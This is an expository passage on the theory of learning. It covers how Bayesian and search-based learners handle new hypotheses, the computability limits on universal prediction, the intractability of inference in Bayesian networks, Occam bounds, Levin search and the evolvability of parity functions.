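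Sterkenburg and de Heide propose treating a new theory as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the learner did. The theory's posterior then starts out equal to its prior and can rise only with new data. Together with a limited reserve, this restores convergence for predictions of the next observation. They conjecture that a stronger form of convergence also holds, but have not proved it.

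To keep this guarantee, the inspector would have to disregard the five positives that made her think of contamination. If contamination gets a prior of one third, it stays at one third, and "dirty" is favoured by two to one. Each further positive multiplies the odds in favour of contamination by five, so contamination becomes more probable than "dirty" after one more positive. But she needs six in total to pass the 3,125 to 1 that Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule gives her immediately.

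Her theory and the memorizer seem to deserve different treatment. Anyone could have described contaminated strips before the tests, whereas the memorizer is a copy of the results. Neither rule accounts for this difference. Both rules also apply whenever someone proposes a new theory, and Sterkenburg and de Heide leave open when a learner should look for one, for example only when the current theories fit the data badly.

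### Hypotheses a learner could represent

Perhaps there is no problem, because a learner never adds to the hypotheses it can represent. Perfors, in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, distinguishes the hypotheses a learner can represent, which she calls latent, from those it is currently considering, which she calls explicit. Latent hypotheses are like all the documents that a standard English typewriter with unlimited paper could produce, which include *The Tempest* but not a poem in Russian. Explicit hypotheses are like the pages typed so far, and thinking of a new theory is like typing a new page.

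Perfors argues that learning can't go beyond the latent hypotheses. If a new hypothesis could be added, either some process would explain how, or it would appear at random with no explanation. A process that explains it defines a larger latent space that already contains the new hypothesis. In the same way, a learner that switches to a Cyrillic keyboard only moves within the space of possible typewriters.

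Perfors uses this to answer the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that people can't acquire a concept by testing hypotheses, because they would already need the concept to state the hypothesis. He concluded that most concepts, including CARBURETOR, are innate. Perfors agrees only in the sense that a brain must be able to represent carburettors, which is different from having the concept available to compare, test and use.

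On this view, a theory can have a positive prior before anyone thinks of it. Under the universal prior, a program of 40 bits has probability 2^-40 whether or not anyone has written it. When a learner comes across it, the prior is already fixed and the old evidence counts in full. This also removes much of the problem with memorizers. A program that reproduces 20 patternless tosses has to be about 20 bits long, so its prior is about a million times smaller, which roughly cancels its million-fold advantage in likelihood. Sterkenburg and de Heide's memorizers were a problem because the learner chose their priors after seeing the data, with no penalty for length.

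The truth still has to be among the latent hypotheses, and no computable prior covers every computable pattern. Even when the truth is latent, this account explains little about how a learner would find it. *The Tempest* is latent in every English typewriter, but that doesn't help someone write it. Perfors accepts this, and separates the question of whether a learner could search its latent space efficiently from the question of what an ideal learner would conclude.

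### Blind variation and aimed guesses

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that new ideas come from blind variation and selective retention. People produce variants without knowing which will be better, then keep the better ones. Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023) take up this proposal in *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*. They call Bayesian inference pure selection, like the replicator equation, and look to random changes in existing ideas for the variety it lacks, which mutation supplies in biology. They build on research that treats learning as constructing programs, including Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2012), who describe learning a theory as a random search.

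Laura Schulz, a developmental psychologist, objects that people use the problem to guide which ideas they come up with. Someone who can't find her keys thinks of places, whereas a blind search through everything she can represent would also have to consider and reject dates and colours.

Campbell answered objections of this kind by arguing that whenever a mental process seems cleverer than blind trial and error, it is using expectations that earlier trial and error established. His example was vision. An animal with eyes can explore many directions without moving, while one without eyes has to bump into things, but sight itself came from evolution's earlier trial and error. Campbell may well be right about where the aim of a search comes from, but this doesn't answer Schulz's point about how people search now. Someone who already knows that keys are in places is no longer searching blindly,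 even if blind search in the distant past explains why she knows it.

Aiming also affects whether the search is Bayesian. Data that suggested a hypothesis can't count again at full strength in testing it. For example, the earlier reading of "01" with flipped digits leaves program A with a posterior of 0.1. If the reading prompts ideas in proportion to their posterior, and the learner then keeps each with a probability equal to its likelihood, A's share falls to 0.012 because the learner has counted the reading twice. The learner could avoid this by correcting for how readily each idea came to mind, as importance sampling does, but people may know little about how readily the data prompted a thought.

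### Small changes to one theory

Bramley and colleagues argue that real conceptual innovation is always local. In their account, a person has one overall model of the world, alters part of it at random, and keeps the change if the result does better. Large random changes almost always make a working model worse, just as they almost always harm a working organism. Their candidate mechanisms come from algorithms that write programs. One such algorithm replaces part of the current program with a randomly generated part, then accepts or rejects the result by a Metropolis–Hastings rule.

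Such a search avoids some of the trouble with "something else", because Metropolis–Hastings compares only two theories at a time and never needs a likelihood for the ones nobody has thought of. The learner does have to test each new theory on the old data, and so must have kept the data or an adequate summary. The starting point can also affect the search for a long time, so two people with the same evidence can hold different theories.

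Another of their mechanisms stores promising pieces of earlier ideas for reuse. Suppose a 30-bit program consists of the same 10-bit piece repeated three times. Coin tosses produce it about once in a billion tries. If the learner has already found the piece and stored it under a 3-bit code, three uses take 9 bits, and the program turns up about once in 512 tries. Programs that use the piece become much easier to find, while others become slightly harder to find because the new code takes some of their probability. This changes the learner's proposal distribution, and if the learner then keeps whatever fits the data, it has in effect changed its prior as well.

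Bramley and colleagues suggest that local search helps explain confirmation bias and anchoring, which is staying too close to a starting point. Peter Wason ran a classic experiment on confirmation bias in 1960. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule. They could propose other triples, hear whether each one obeyed it, and announce the rule when they felt sure. The rule allowed any three numbers in increasing order. Six got it right without first announcing a wrong rule. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any.

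People typically guess first that the numbers go up by two, and test this with a triple like 8, 10, 12. The answer is yes, but both the guess and the true rule predict a yes with certainty, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change, however many tests of this kind people run. Testing 1, 2, 3 would rule out the guess immediately. Wason's result fits a search that starts from one idea and stays close to it, but it would also fit people who considered many rules from the start and gave the specific ones much higher priors. The order of each person's guesses would be better evidence than the final count, since a local search should move through similar rules.

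## What computable learners can and cannot learn

Wason's participants may have stayed close to their first guesses. A learner with unlimited time can instead work through every hypothesis it can state. But if that learner is a computer program, there are patterns it can never learn, even though another program could print them.

Researchers usually use a prediction game to study what computable learners can learn. A sequence of 0s and 1s appears one digit at a time, and the learner predicts each digit before seeing it. The sequence is computable, meaning that some program could print its digits in order, forever.

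### Two methods that always work in principle

Suppose for now that the learner doesn't have to be a program. It has a list of hypotheses, possibly infinite, that includes the true one, and each hypothesis specifies every digit of a sequence. Belot (2024) points out in *Mechanical Turkeys* that learning by enumeration and Bayesian updating both always work under these conditions.

If the true hypothesis is 1,000th on the list, enumeration makes at most 999 mistakes, because it permanently drops the hypothesis it was using after each wrong prediction and only 999 hypotheses come before the true one.

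A Bayesian gives every hypothesis a positive prior. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.001. Some finite set of false hypotheses holds all the remaining prior except at most 0.000001. Once the data have refuted that set, the surviving hypotheses have a total prior of at most 0.001001, so the true one has a posterior of at least 0.999. Its posterior gets as close to 1 as we like once the data have refuted enough of the false hypotheses.

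The Bayesian can also make fewer mistakes than enumeration. Whenever it puts at least half of its probability on the wrong digit, the correct digit refutes hypotheses that hold at least half of the surviving prior. With 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, this can happen at most ten times, whereas enumeration might make 1,023 mistakes. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) generalizes this bound to hypotheses that assign probabilities to the digits. Each predictor's score is the sum of -log2 of the probability it gave to each digit that appeared, so lower scores are better. The Bayesian's score exceeds that of any predictor on its list by at most -log2 of that predictor's prior, which is ten for a prior of 1/1,024. This holds for every sequence, including those that no program could print.

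Every program is a finite string of symbols, so all the computable sequences can be put in one list. Both methods would learn all of them if the learner had that list.

### Doing the opposite of every prediction

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no program can learn every computable sequence. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018) writes in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam took Carnap to be designing a "universal learning machine" and offered a proof that no such machine can exist.

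Any program that always predicts the next binary digit, whatever data it receives, gets every digit of some computable sequence wrong. The first digit of that sequence is the opposite of what the program predicts with no data. Each later digit is the opposite of what it predicts when given all the earlier digits. Another program can compute the sequence because each prediction arrives after a finite time.

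For example, suppose a program predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie, and each digit of the sequence is the opposite of its prediction. The program first predicts 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then predicts 1, so the next digit is 0, which restores the tie. The whole sequence is 101010..., a pattern that most people would spot. We could add a rule to continue the alternation if the digits have alternated from the start. But the improved program would still get every digit wrong on another sequence, which begins 1001101010.

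The same trick, called a diagonal argument because it uses the digits on the diagonal of the table, shows that no program can produce the list that enumeration needs. In the language of four programs, A's first digit is 0, B's second is 1, C's third is 1 and D's fourth is 0. The string 1001 has the opposite digit in each place, so none of the four prints it. If a program could list all the computable sequences, we could go down its list in the same way and compute a sequence that isn't on it. A program can list all programs, but many of them stop printing at some point, and no general method can identify which ones.

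A computable prior has the same weakness. This time, always choose a digit to which the prior gives a probability of at most 1/2. After 30 digits, the prior has given the string so far a probability of less than one in a billion, and this figure goes on falling towards zero. If the prior had given the whole sequence any positive probability, the figure could never have fallen below that. So every computable prior gives some computable sequence a probability of 0, and its predictions for that sequence never improve. (A program that only approximates the probabilities may be unable to tell whether one is exactly 1/2, but choosing a digit with a probability below 0.51 works just as well.)

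Carnap replied that he wanted to cover only laws in which each digit depends on a fixed number of the digits just before it. He wrote that no physicist would take seriously Putnam's example of a law that makes the prime-numbered places red. This restriction avoids the contradiction, since a program can list all the deterministic laws of Carnap's kind, but the resulting method leaves out a pattern people can recognize.

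Putnam thought that scientists escape his argument because they choose among theories that people have proposed, taking the first on the list that fits the data. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, finds that this doesn't favour enumeration over Bayesian updating. If the theories come from outside the method, a Bayesian could use the same theories. If a program generates them, the diagonal argument applies to the program and the method together.

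### How Solomonoff induction escapes

Solomonoff's universal prior gives positive probability to every computable sequence, so its predictions eventually succeed on all of them. Putnam's argument implies that no program can compute the prior. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this with the same kind of opposite sequence and work out how closely a program can approximate the prior.

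A program can approximate the universal prior probability of a string from below. It runs all programs side by side and adds 2^-l whenever a program of l bits prints the string. The total never falls, and it approaches the correct value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can rise or fall as the computation continues.

For example, suppose we run the four programs side by side to predict the digit after "01", and C is the first to print enough digits. C prints a 1 next, so the estimated probability of a 1 is 1. When B finishes, the estimate falls to 1/3, and when D finishes, it rises to 1/2, which is correct. We know when to stop because there are only four programs, but if we run all programs, another may always turn up and change the estimate by an unknown amount. Leike and Hutter compare the procedure to an "anytime algorithm", which we can stop whenever we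 like for a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to the correct one if we wait long enough, but we can't know how long that is.

Sterkenburg objects that anyone who uses the method has to decide when to stop. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so it fails on some computable sequence. If no program could make it, the method isn't really usable. He also questions what advantage the universal prior has over a plain mixture of all computable probability distributions. The mixture is uncomputable too, but it learns every computable sequence, and its probabilities for the next digit add up to 1. The universal prior's probabilities may add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. Leike and Hutter show that, for some universal computers, removing such programs makes it impossible for any program to approximate the predictions, even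 in the long run.

Sterkenburg shows that the diagonal argument also applies to predictors that a program can only approximate in the long run, so no predictor of this kind can learn everything that the others can. The same is true at every higher level of the computability hierarchy.

### Learners that may never answer

Putnam's construction makes each digit the opposite of the one the program predicts, so it needs a prediction at every step. If a program may run forever without answering, there may be no way to tell a slow prediction from one that will never come. Belot therefore includes such programs among his learners. By his definition, a program learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes and fails to answer only finitely often.

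Self-describing sequences show what this freedom makes possible. If all programs are numbered, a sequence is self-describing when it begins with k 0s followed by a 1, and program number k prints the whole sequence. A learner can predict 0 until the first 1 appears, count the 0s before it, and run the program with that number to get the remaining digits. Its only mistake is on the first 1. If the sequence isn't self-describing, though, that program might never print anything, and the learner would wait forever.

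No learner that always answers can do as well. For each k, there is a sequence that starts with k 0s and a 1, and in which every later digit is the opposite of what the learner predicts. The recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, roughly lets us write programs that use their own numbers. It guarantees that for some k, program number k prints the sequence for k. That sequence is therefore self-describing, and the learner gets every digit after the first 1 wrong.

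No computable learner can learn every computable sequence, even if it is allowed to give no prediction on some strings. Every string begins some computable sequence, so if a learner could learn them all, every string would have a continuation on which it makes a prediction. A program could search for such a continuation, append the opposite of the learner's prediction, and repeat from the resulting string. This would produce a computable sequence on which the learner makes infinitely many mistakes. Belot attributes the result to Podnieks, who published it in 1974.

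A year later, Podnieks described a learner whose error rate goes to zero on every computable sequence. After n digits, it considers only the programs numbered up to log2 n, which is 10 after 1,024 digits and about 20 after a million. It runs them side by side and predicts the next digit with the first program it finds that reproduces all the digits so far and supplies another.

A program that has given a wrong prediction can't reproduce the data afterwards, so the learner makes at most one mistake for each program it considers. If program number N prints the sequence, it joins the candidates after 2^N digits, and from then on the learner always gets an answer. The number of wrong or missing predictions in the first n digits is therefore at most

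2^N + log2 n

If N is 10, this allows about 1,044 failures in the first million digits, or 0.1 per cent, and only about ten more in the first billion. The learner may keep failing forever, but the number of failures allowed rises by at most one each time the number of digits doubles. The guarantee can take a long time to become useful, because if N is 40 it sets no limit on failures in the first trillion digits.

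Belot takes Podnieks's learner as evidence that the advantage of learners that can fail to answer doesn't depend entirely on coding tricks. The self-describing sequences may seem contrived because each one specifies the program for the learner to run, but Podnieks's learner works without that information.

Learning by enumeration can't match Podnieks's learner. It chooses from a computable list of sequences. If the data match none of them, it can't make a prediction, and more data won't help. To keep its error rate below one half on every computable sequence, it would need a prediction for every string. But then it would be wrong every time on the computable sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts. Podnieks's learner avoids this by using whichever program reproduces the data first, rather than waiting for the lowest-numbered one, which might never produce an output. A learner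 that must choose the simplest hypothesis that fits, from a computable list, can't do this.

Enumeration also fails on some smaller sets of sequences, even though another computable learner can learn every sequence in them. Belot's example combines certain self-describing sequences with others that are all 0s from some point on. If an enumeration learner gives no answer after some string of the right form, it fails on the sequence that continues that string with 0s forever. If it always answers, it is wrong at least half the time on one of the self-describing sequences.

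### What computable Bayesians give up

We usually expect a Bayesian who has learned a pattern to become nearly certain of the next digit. Belot proves that a Bayesian with a computable prior can do this for every sequence in a set only if some program that always answers can learn the whole set. We can turn the prior into a program that predicts 0 when the prior's probability of 0 is above a threshold slightly over one half, and predicts 1 otherwise. Belot shows that some such threshold never exactly equals any of the prior's probabilities, so the program can always tell which side of it they are on and always answers. The program eventually predicts correctly on any sequence where the Bayesian becomes nearly certain of the next digit. So no computable Bayesian becomes nearly certain of the next digit on every self-describing sequence.

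Under a weaker standard, a learner succeeds if, from some point on, the correct digit always gets more than half of the probability. By this standard, a computable Bayesian can match any computable learner. Its prior is built by simulating the learner. Each possible next digit starts with a probability of 1/2, and if the learner predicts a digit after k steps, that digit's probability rises by 1/10^(k+1). For example, a prediction after five steps raises it to 0.500001. If the learner never makes a prediction, the probabilities stay at 1/2. A program can calculate these probabilities to any accuracy without knowing whether a prediction will come, because a late one hardly changes them. Together they define a prior over sequences, and updating it by Bayes' rule leads to the same predictions as the learner's.

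This makes every computable learner Bayesian only in a weak sense. The prior contains a copy of the learner, so appealing to the prior doesn't explain why the learner succeeds. A probability of 0.500001 also has little practical use. On a one-dollar bet at even odds, the Bayesian would expect to gain two millionths of a dollar. A fee of one cent per bet would stop it from betting, even if it would have won every bet.

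A better prior could often be more confident, but not always. Suppose a computable prior eventually favours the correct digit on every self-describing sequence. Belot shows that for any band around one half, such as 49.9 to 50.1 per cent, there is a self-describing sequence on which the prior's probabilities fall within the band infinitely often.

The Bayesian may also have to ignore what it knows about the source of the data. If it is certain that a program is printing the data, its prior should give the computable sequences a total probability of 1. Because these sequences can all be put in one list, such a prior divides its probability among individual sequences. Belot proves that no computable prior of this kind eventually predicts every self-describing sequence correctly.

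His proof assumes that the prior gives every finite string some probability, so after any string, at least one sequence on the list is still possible. The Bayesian would learn that sequence if the data kept following it, so a program can always find a continuation after which the Bayesian favours one digit as the next. The program adds that continuation and then the other digit, and searches again. By the recursion theorem, some self-describing sequence is built this way, and the Bayesian gets infinitely many of its digits wrong.

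To learn all the self-describing sequences, a computable Bayesian must therefore give some probability to the data not being computable, even though it knows the data are computable. Its beliefs then conflict with what it knows, but its eventual predictions don't suffer. This conflict matters more if we want a Bayesian's probabilities to express what it knows than if we only want them to guide its guesses. Belot leaves open whether a Bayesian that is certain the data are computable could still bring its error rate to zero on every computable sequence, but he conjectures that it couldn't.

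### Naming the program instead of the next digit

An older theorem seems to contradict the claim that computable Bayesians can match any computable learner. In *Mechanical learners pay a price for Bayesianism*, Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1988) call a learner mechanical if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could simulate it. They describe a learning problem with four properties.

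- Some Bayesian learner that isn't mechanical solves the problem.
- Some mechanical learner that isn't Bayesian solves it.
- Some mechanical learner behaves like a Bayesian on it.
- No mechanical Bayesian learner solves it.

The third property rules out the possibility that the fourth is true only because no program could carry out the updating. Some programs can behave like a Bayesian on this problem and others can solve it, but no program can do both.

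The theorem doesn't conflict with Belot's result because the two concern different tasks. Ackerman, Freer and Roy explain in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (2010) that the learner sees random draws from an unknown set and has to identify the set by number, in a numbering of all the sets whose members a program can list. A Bayesian learner has to name a set with the highest posterior. In Belot's game, the learner only has to predict the next digit, not identify what is producing it. A learner whose prior favours the correct digit by only a millionth predicts correctly, but it may not have singled out any hypothesis.

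A computable Bayesian is limited in what it can identify, even when the data are ordinary computable sequences. In this setting, a learner that names the most probable program is in effect learning by enumeration, in order of prior probability, and has the same limits. Belot credits this observation to Juhl. In *Bayesianism and reliable scientific inquiry* (1993), Juhl proves that for any solvable problem of a general type, some prior leads a Bayesian to the solution, but that this isn't true for agents with computational limits.

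Belot cites a 1976 result by Wiehagen that computable learners can complete some identification tasks only if they sometimes guess a program that the data have already contradicted. A Bayesian who names the most probable hypothesis can't do this, because a contradicted hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.

Martin and Osherson (1995), in *A note on the use of probabilities by mechanical learners*, consider a learner that has to decide whether an infinite sequence of heads and tails belongs to a particular set. A learner that doesn't have to be computable can succeed by calculating, after each toss, the probability that the sequence belongs to the set. They show that a computable learner shouldn't, in general, use this method.

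### Posteriors that no program can compute

Bayesian updating can also be impossible for a program. Ackerman and colleagues prove that for some models, no program can compute the posterior, even though a program can sample the hypothesis and the data together to any accuracy.

The difficulty arises when the data are real numbers. Any exact value may then have probability 0, so the simple form of Bayes' rule doesn't apply. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they choose a fraction between 0 and 1 at random, with every fraction having some chance. If it lands tails, they choose a point between 0 and 1 with all points equally likely, which is almost certain to give an irrational number. Anyone who knew the number exactly could tell how the coin had landed. But a program has to answer after reading finitely many digits, and both fractions and irrational numbers begin with those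 digits. According to Ackerman and colleagues, Roy found much the same difficulty in a 2011 analysis of the problem that Osherson, Stob and Weinstein constructed.

The example is extreme, because an arbitrarily small change in the number can reverse the answer. Ackerman and colleagues also construct a model in which the posterior varies smoothly with the data, but no program can compute it. Such a program could be used to decide which programs eventually halt, which Turing proved impossible. So no algorithm, however slow, can perform Bayesian inference in general.

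This limit affects fewer learners than Putnam's does. When the data are discrete, as in the prediction game, a program can compute the posterior from a computable model, so Putnam's argument doesn't depend on difficulty with updating. Ackerman and colleagues also show that a program can compute the posterior for continuous data if it can compute the relevant probability densities.

The posterior may also be computable if each measurement includes an independent random error with a sufficiently smooth distribution, even when the posterior for an exact measurement isn't. In the coin example, a reading of 0.5 with a typical error of 0.01 is too imprecise to show whether the number is a fraction. The posterior then depends only on how much probability each method of choosing the number puts near 0.5, which a program can estimate from the first few digits of the reading.

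## What search can learn at a feasible cost

Even when a program can compute a posterior, the calculation may take longer than any agent has. Researchers have studied this problem mainly for Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables connected by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Inference means calculating the probabilities of some variables from the observed values of others.

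### Puzzles hidden in a network

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem whose proposed answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that Cooper's result holds because networks can encode logical puzzles.

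Suppose a puzzle asks for 100 yes-or-no answers that meet a list of conditions, each involving only a few of the answers. We can build a network in which a fair coin toss sets each answer, and a final variable is true if the answers meet all the conditions and false otherwise. The probability that this variable is true is the number of solutions divided by 2^100. Anyone who could calculate it exactly would know whether the puzzle has a solution.

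Accepting a rough estimate does not always make the problem easier. When solutions are rare, the probability is so close to 0 that "0" is an excellent guess, but the right evidence magnifies the difference between no solutions and one. We can add to the network an extra coin and a light that comes on in two cases. In one case, the extra coin lands heads and the 100 answers solve the puzzle. In the other, it lands tails and the 100 tosses, along with ten more, all land heads. When the light is on, the extra coin must have landed tails if the puzzle has no solution, but heads is at least 1,024 times as probable as tails if there is even one. The posterior for heads is therefore either 0 or above 0.999, so an estimate within 0.49 of the correct value would show whether the puzzle has a solution.

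Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. The textbook chapter *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, states that this holds for guaranteeing any absolute error below one half. Huggins adds that the result also covers randomized methods, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. If the puzzle in the example has one solution, rejection sampling would need about 2.5 × 10^30 draws for the light to come on once.

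Psychologists who describe the mind as Bayesian often say that it only approximates Bayesian calculations. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, reply that approximation alone can't make these calculations feasible. Their example is the search for the most probable explanation, the combination of true and false hypotheses with the highest posterior. Finding it is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is nearly as probable, or one whose posterior reaches some fixed threshold. They argue that when an approximate algorithm runs quickly and does well, it is because its inputs come from a restricted set on which the problem is easier. They want modellers to specify that set and show that people's problems belong to it.

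Networks with low tree-width, roughly those that are close to being trees, form one such set. The earlier tracking problem, in which the running program may change after each digit, is a chain. With four programs and 100 digits, there are 4^100 possible histories, or about 1.6 × 10^60. But each state depends only on the one before, so the tracker can update four probabilities after each digit without storing the histories. Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that exact inference is feasible if both the tree-width and the number of values per variable are small, and that researchers know less about what makes approximation feasible.

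Another restriction is on the probabilities themselves. Huggins describes a 1997 algorithm by Dagum and Luby that quickly gives good approximations if no variable's probabilities change by too large a ratio when the variables pointing to it change. The puzzle network breaks this condition because its answers make the final variable certain to be true or certain to be false. Computer programs also break it because their internal steps are deterministic, and randomly flipping their output digits doesn't change that.

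### Learning from a hypothesis that fits

A searcher doesn't need a posterior to learn. Suppose each hypothesis is a rule for sorting emails into junk and non-junk, and the searcher has m correctly sorted emails, drawn independently from the same source as future ones. A hypothesis's error is the probability that it gets a new email wrong. Before looking at the examples, we give each hypothesis h a positive weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 - δ, every hypothesis that fits all m examples has an error of at most

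(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / m

This is the Occam bound. To prove it, take a hypothesis h with error e. It fits m independent examples with probability (1 - e)^m, which is at most exp(-em). If e is above the bound, that probability is less than P(h) × δ. The probability that at least one such hypothesis fits is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which is less than δ because the weights P(h) add up to at most 1.

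For a 20-bit program with weight 2^-20, with m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the two logarithms are 13.9 and 3.0, so if the program fits every example, its error is at most about 1.7 per cent. This bound holds whether the searcher found the program by random draws, by hill climbing or by asking someone else, because it covers all the hypotheses at once.

The weights look like a prior, but the bound holds even if nobody believes them. Badly chosen weights only make it looser. A program that memorizes the 1,000 labels needs about 1,000 bits, which puts the bound on its error rate at 70 per cent. That is worse than tossing a coin, so the perfect fit gives no reason to trust the program. The weights must still be independent of the examples. If a searcher looked at the labels first, they could give the memorizer a weight of 1/2, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

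For hypotheses that don't fit perfectly, a similar argument limits how far the true error can exceed the error on the examples. The limit is the square root of (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m), which is about 9 percentage points for the 20-bit program.

A hypothesis that needs few examples can still be hard to find. The table shows how many examples are enough to bring the bound down to 1 per cent, with δ still at 0.05, and how many random draws it takes on average to produce a particular program.

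| Length of program | Examples | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1,686 | 1 million |
| 40 bits | 3,072 | 1.1 trillion |
| 100 bits | 7,231 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe the same difference. If each guess produces the target with probability p, a search takes at most about 1/p guesses on average, while the data it needs grow only with log(1/p). Buzaglo and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove a bound of this kind for rejection sampling. They also show that, given enough data, hypotheses with large errors very likely make up only a small share of those that fit the data. So if a random search can run long enough to find a hypothesis that fits, that hypothesis will probably predict well.

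### Sharing time among programs

Counting draws leaves out the time it takes to run each program. Levin's procedure limits the total computing time by giving each program of l bits a fraction 2^-l of it. If a program of l bits can find and check a solution in t steps, the whole search will find a solution within about 2^l × t steps.

In the language of four programs, suppose A runs forever without printing anything and C solves the problem in 10 steps. C gets an eighth of the time, so the search ends after about 80 steps instead of getting stuck on A.

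A single computer can do this in rounds. In round k it runs every program of up to k bits from the beginning, giving a program of l bits 2^(k-l) steps. With a prefix-free code, round k takes at most 2^k steps in total. The solver finishes in the first round where 2^(k-l) is at least t. Since each round's limit is twice the previous one, all the rounds up to and including that one take less than 4 × 2^l × t steps. For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, this limit is about four billion steps.

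The searcher must be able to recognize a solution. This is easy when factoring a large number, since we can multiply the proposed factors, but hard when choosing the best move in chess. In learning, the searcher can check whether a hypothesis fits the examples, and the Occam bound then limits the hypothesis's error on new examples. The search favours programs with a low value of l + log2 t, where l is the program's length in bits and t is its running time, so doubling the running time delays a program as much as adding one bit to its length. The search stops at the first success, so it doesn't sample from a posterior.

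The factor 2^l stays the same as the problems get larger. If some program quickly solves every solvable yes-or-no puzzle, then Levin search does too, apart from this constant factor, even if nobody knows that program. But if the program is 1,000 bits long, the factor is about 10^301, so the guarantee is useful only when a very short program solves the problem.

### Moving the test into the generator

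A searcher can avoid much of this computation by not producing candidates that are bound to fail. In *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, Bennett and Dietterich study how to do this by moving knowledge from the test into the generator. In the simplest case, a program solves an equation by trying whole numbers until one works. Rearranging the equation first gives a generator that produces only the answer, so no test is needed.

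In the Sudoku example, even a partial change to the generator greatly reduces the number of possible grids. If the generator puts the digits 1 to 9 in each row in a random order, no row repeats a digit, and the number of possible grids falls from about 2 × 10^77 to 1.1 × 10^50. The search still has to test the columns and boxes.

Bennett and Dietterich took up Allen Newell's suggestion that all problem-solving methods in AI might be improvements on generate-and-test. They tried to derive several standard methods by moving tests into the generator, including hill climbing and heuristic search, which builds a solution piece by piece. Moving tests was powerful, but sometimes they also had to reformulate the problem in other ways. The improvements also make a method less general. A generator of whole numbers can be reused for another equation by changing the test, but a generator that produces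 only the answer to the first equation can't. Some tests also contain nothing that a searcher can use, as with a well-designed combination safe, which can be opened only by trying combinations.

Moving a test into the generator doesn't have to change the posterior. Once "01" has been observed, a generator that never proposes A and draws B, C and D in the ratio 2:1:1 gives the same survivors as rejection sampling, with half the draws. The Occam bound doesn't improve, because its weights have to be fixed before seeing the data, and A was excluded using the data.

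Knowledge from earlier problems can reduce both the number of draws a search needs and the bound on its error. In the earlier example of a 30-bit program made from a stored piece, reusing the piece cut the draws from a billion to about 512. If the piece came from other work, reusing it also lowers the Occam bound for 1,000 examples from 2.4 to 0.9 per cent.

### Parity and natural selection

In a breeding population, selection depends on how well a candidate does overall. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist, asked in *Evolvability* (2009) what a population could evolve through such selection in a reasonable time. In his model, a genome gives a yes-or-no response to each situation, and each situation has an ideal response. A genome scores +1 for an ideal response and -1 for any other, and its performance is its average score over the situations that occur. In each generation, a limited number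 of mutants face a limited number of situations. If some mutants do clearly better than the parent, one of them replaces it. Otherwise the successor is a genome that does about as well as the parent. A class of functions is evolvable if this process very probably gets close to any ideal function in the class, while the numbers of generations, mutants and situations grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

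Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the evolvable classes are exactly those that are efficiently learnable from correlational statistical queries. In such a query, the learner proposes a function and finds out roughly how well it correlates with the target, but never sees the right answer for any single situation.

Some functions are easy to learn this way. Suppose the ideal response is "yes" when at least two of three features are present, and each feature is present half the time. A genome that responds to only one of the features is right 75 per cent of the time, so selection can start from that genome and improve on it.

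Parity functions give no such partial credit. Each one depends on a hidden subset of n binary digits, and its output is 1 if an odd number of the digits in the subset are 1s. If all inputs are equally likely, any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of them. A guess that gets the subset right except for one digit therefore scores the same as one that gets it completely wrong.

Using other functions as guesses doesn't help much. The squared correlations of a yes-or-no function with all 2^n parity functions add up to 1, so the function can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with at most 100 of them. If the learner can only detect correlations of at least 0.1, a query that finds none rules out at most 100 possibilities. With 20 digits, the learner may need about 10,000 queries, and with 100 digits about 10^28. Detecting smaller correlations would reduce the number of queries but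 increase the number of examples needed for each by about the same factor. Parity functions are therefore not evolvable in this model.

A learner that sees individual examples can use algebra. With three digits, let s1, s2 and s3 be 1 if the subset contains the corresponding digit and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have the answers 1, 1 and 0. Counting 1 + 1 as 0, we get

s1 + s2 = 1
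s2 + s3 = 1
s1 + s2 + s3 = 0

The top and bottom equations together give s3 = 1. The middle one then gives s2 = 0, and so s1 = 1. The subset is the first and third digits.

For 100 digits, 110 random examples identify the subset with more than 99.9 per cent probability, and solving the equations takes about a million elementary steps. In Bennett and Dietterich's terms, the algebra moves the whole test into the generator. The algebra fails if some answers are wrong, because the equations then contradict each other. If one answer in ten is wrong, roughly twice as many examples would still contain enough information to identify the subset, but nobody knows a fast way to find it when there are many digits.

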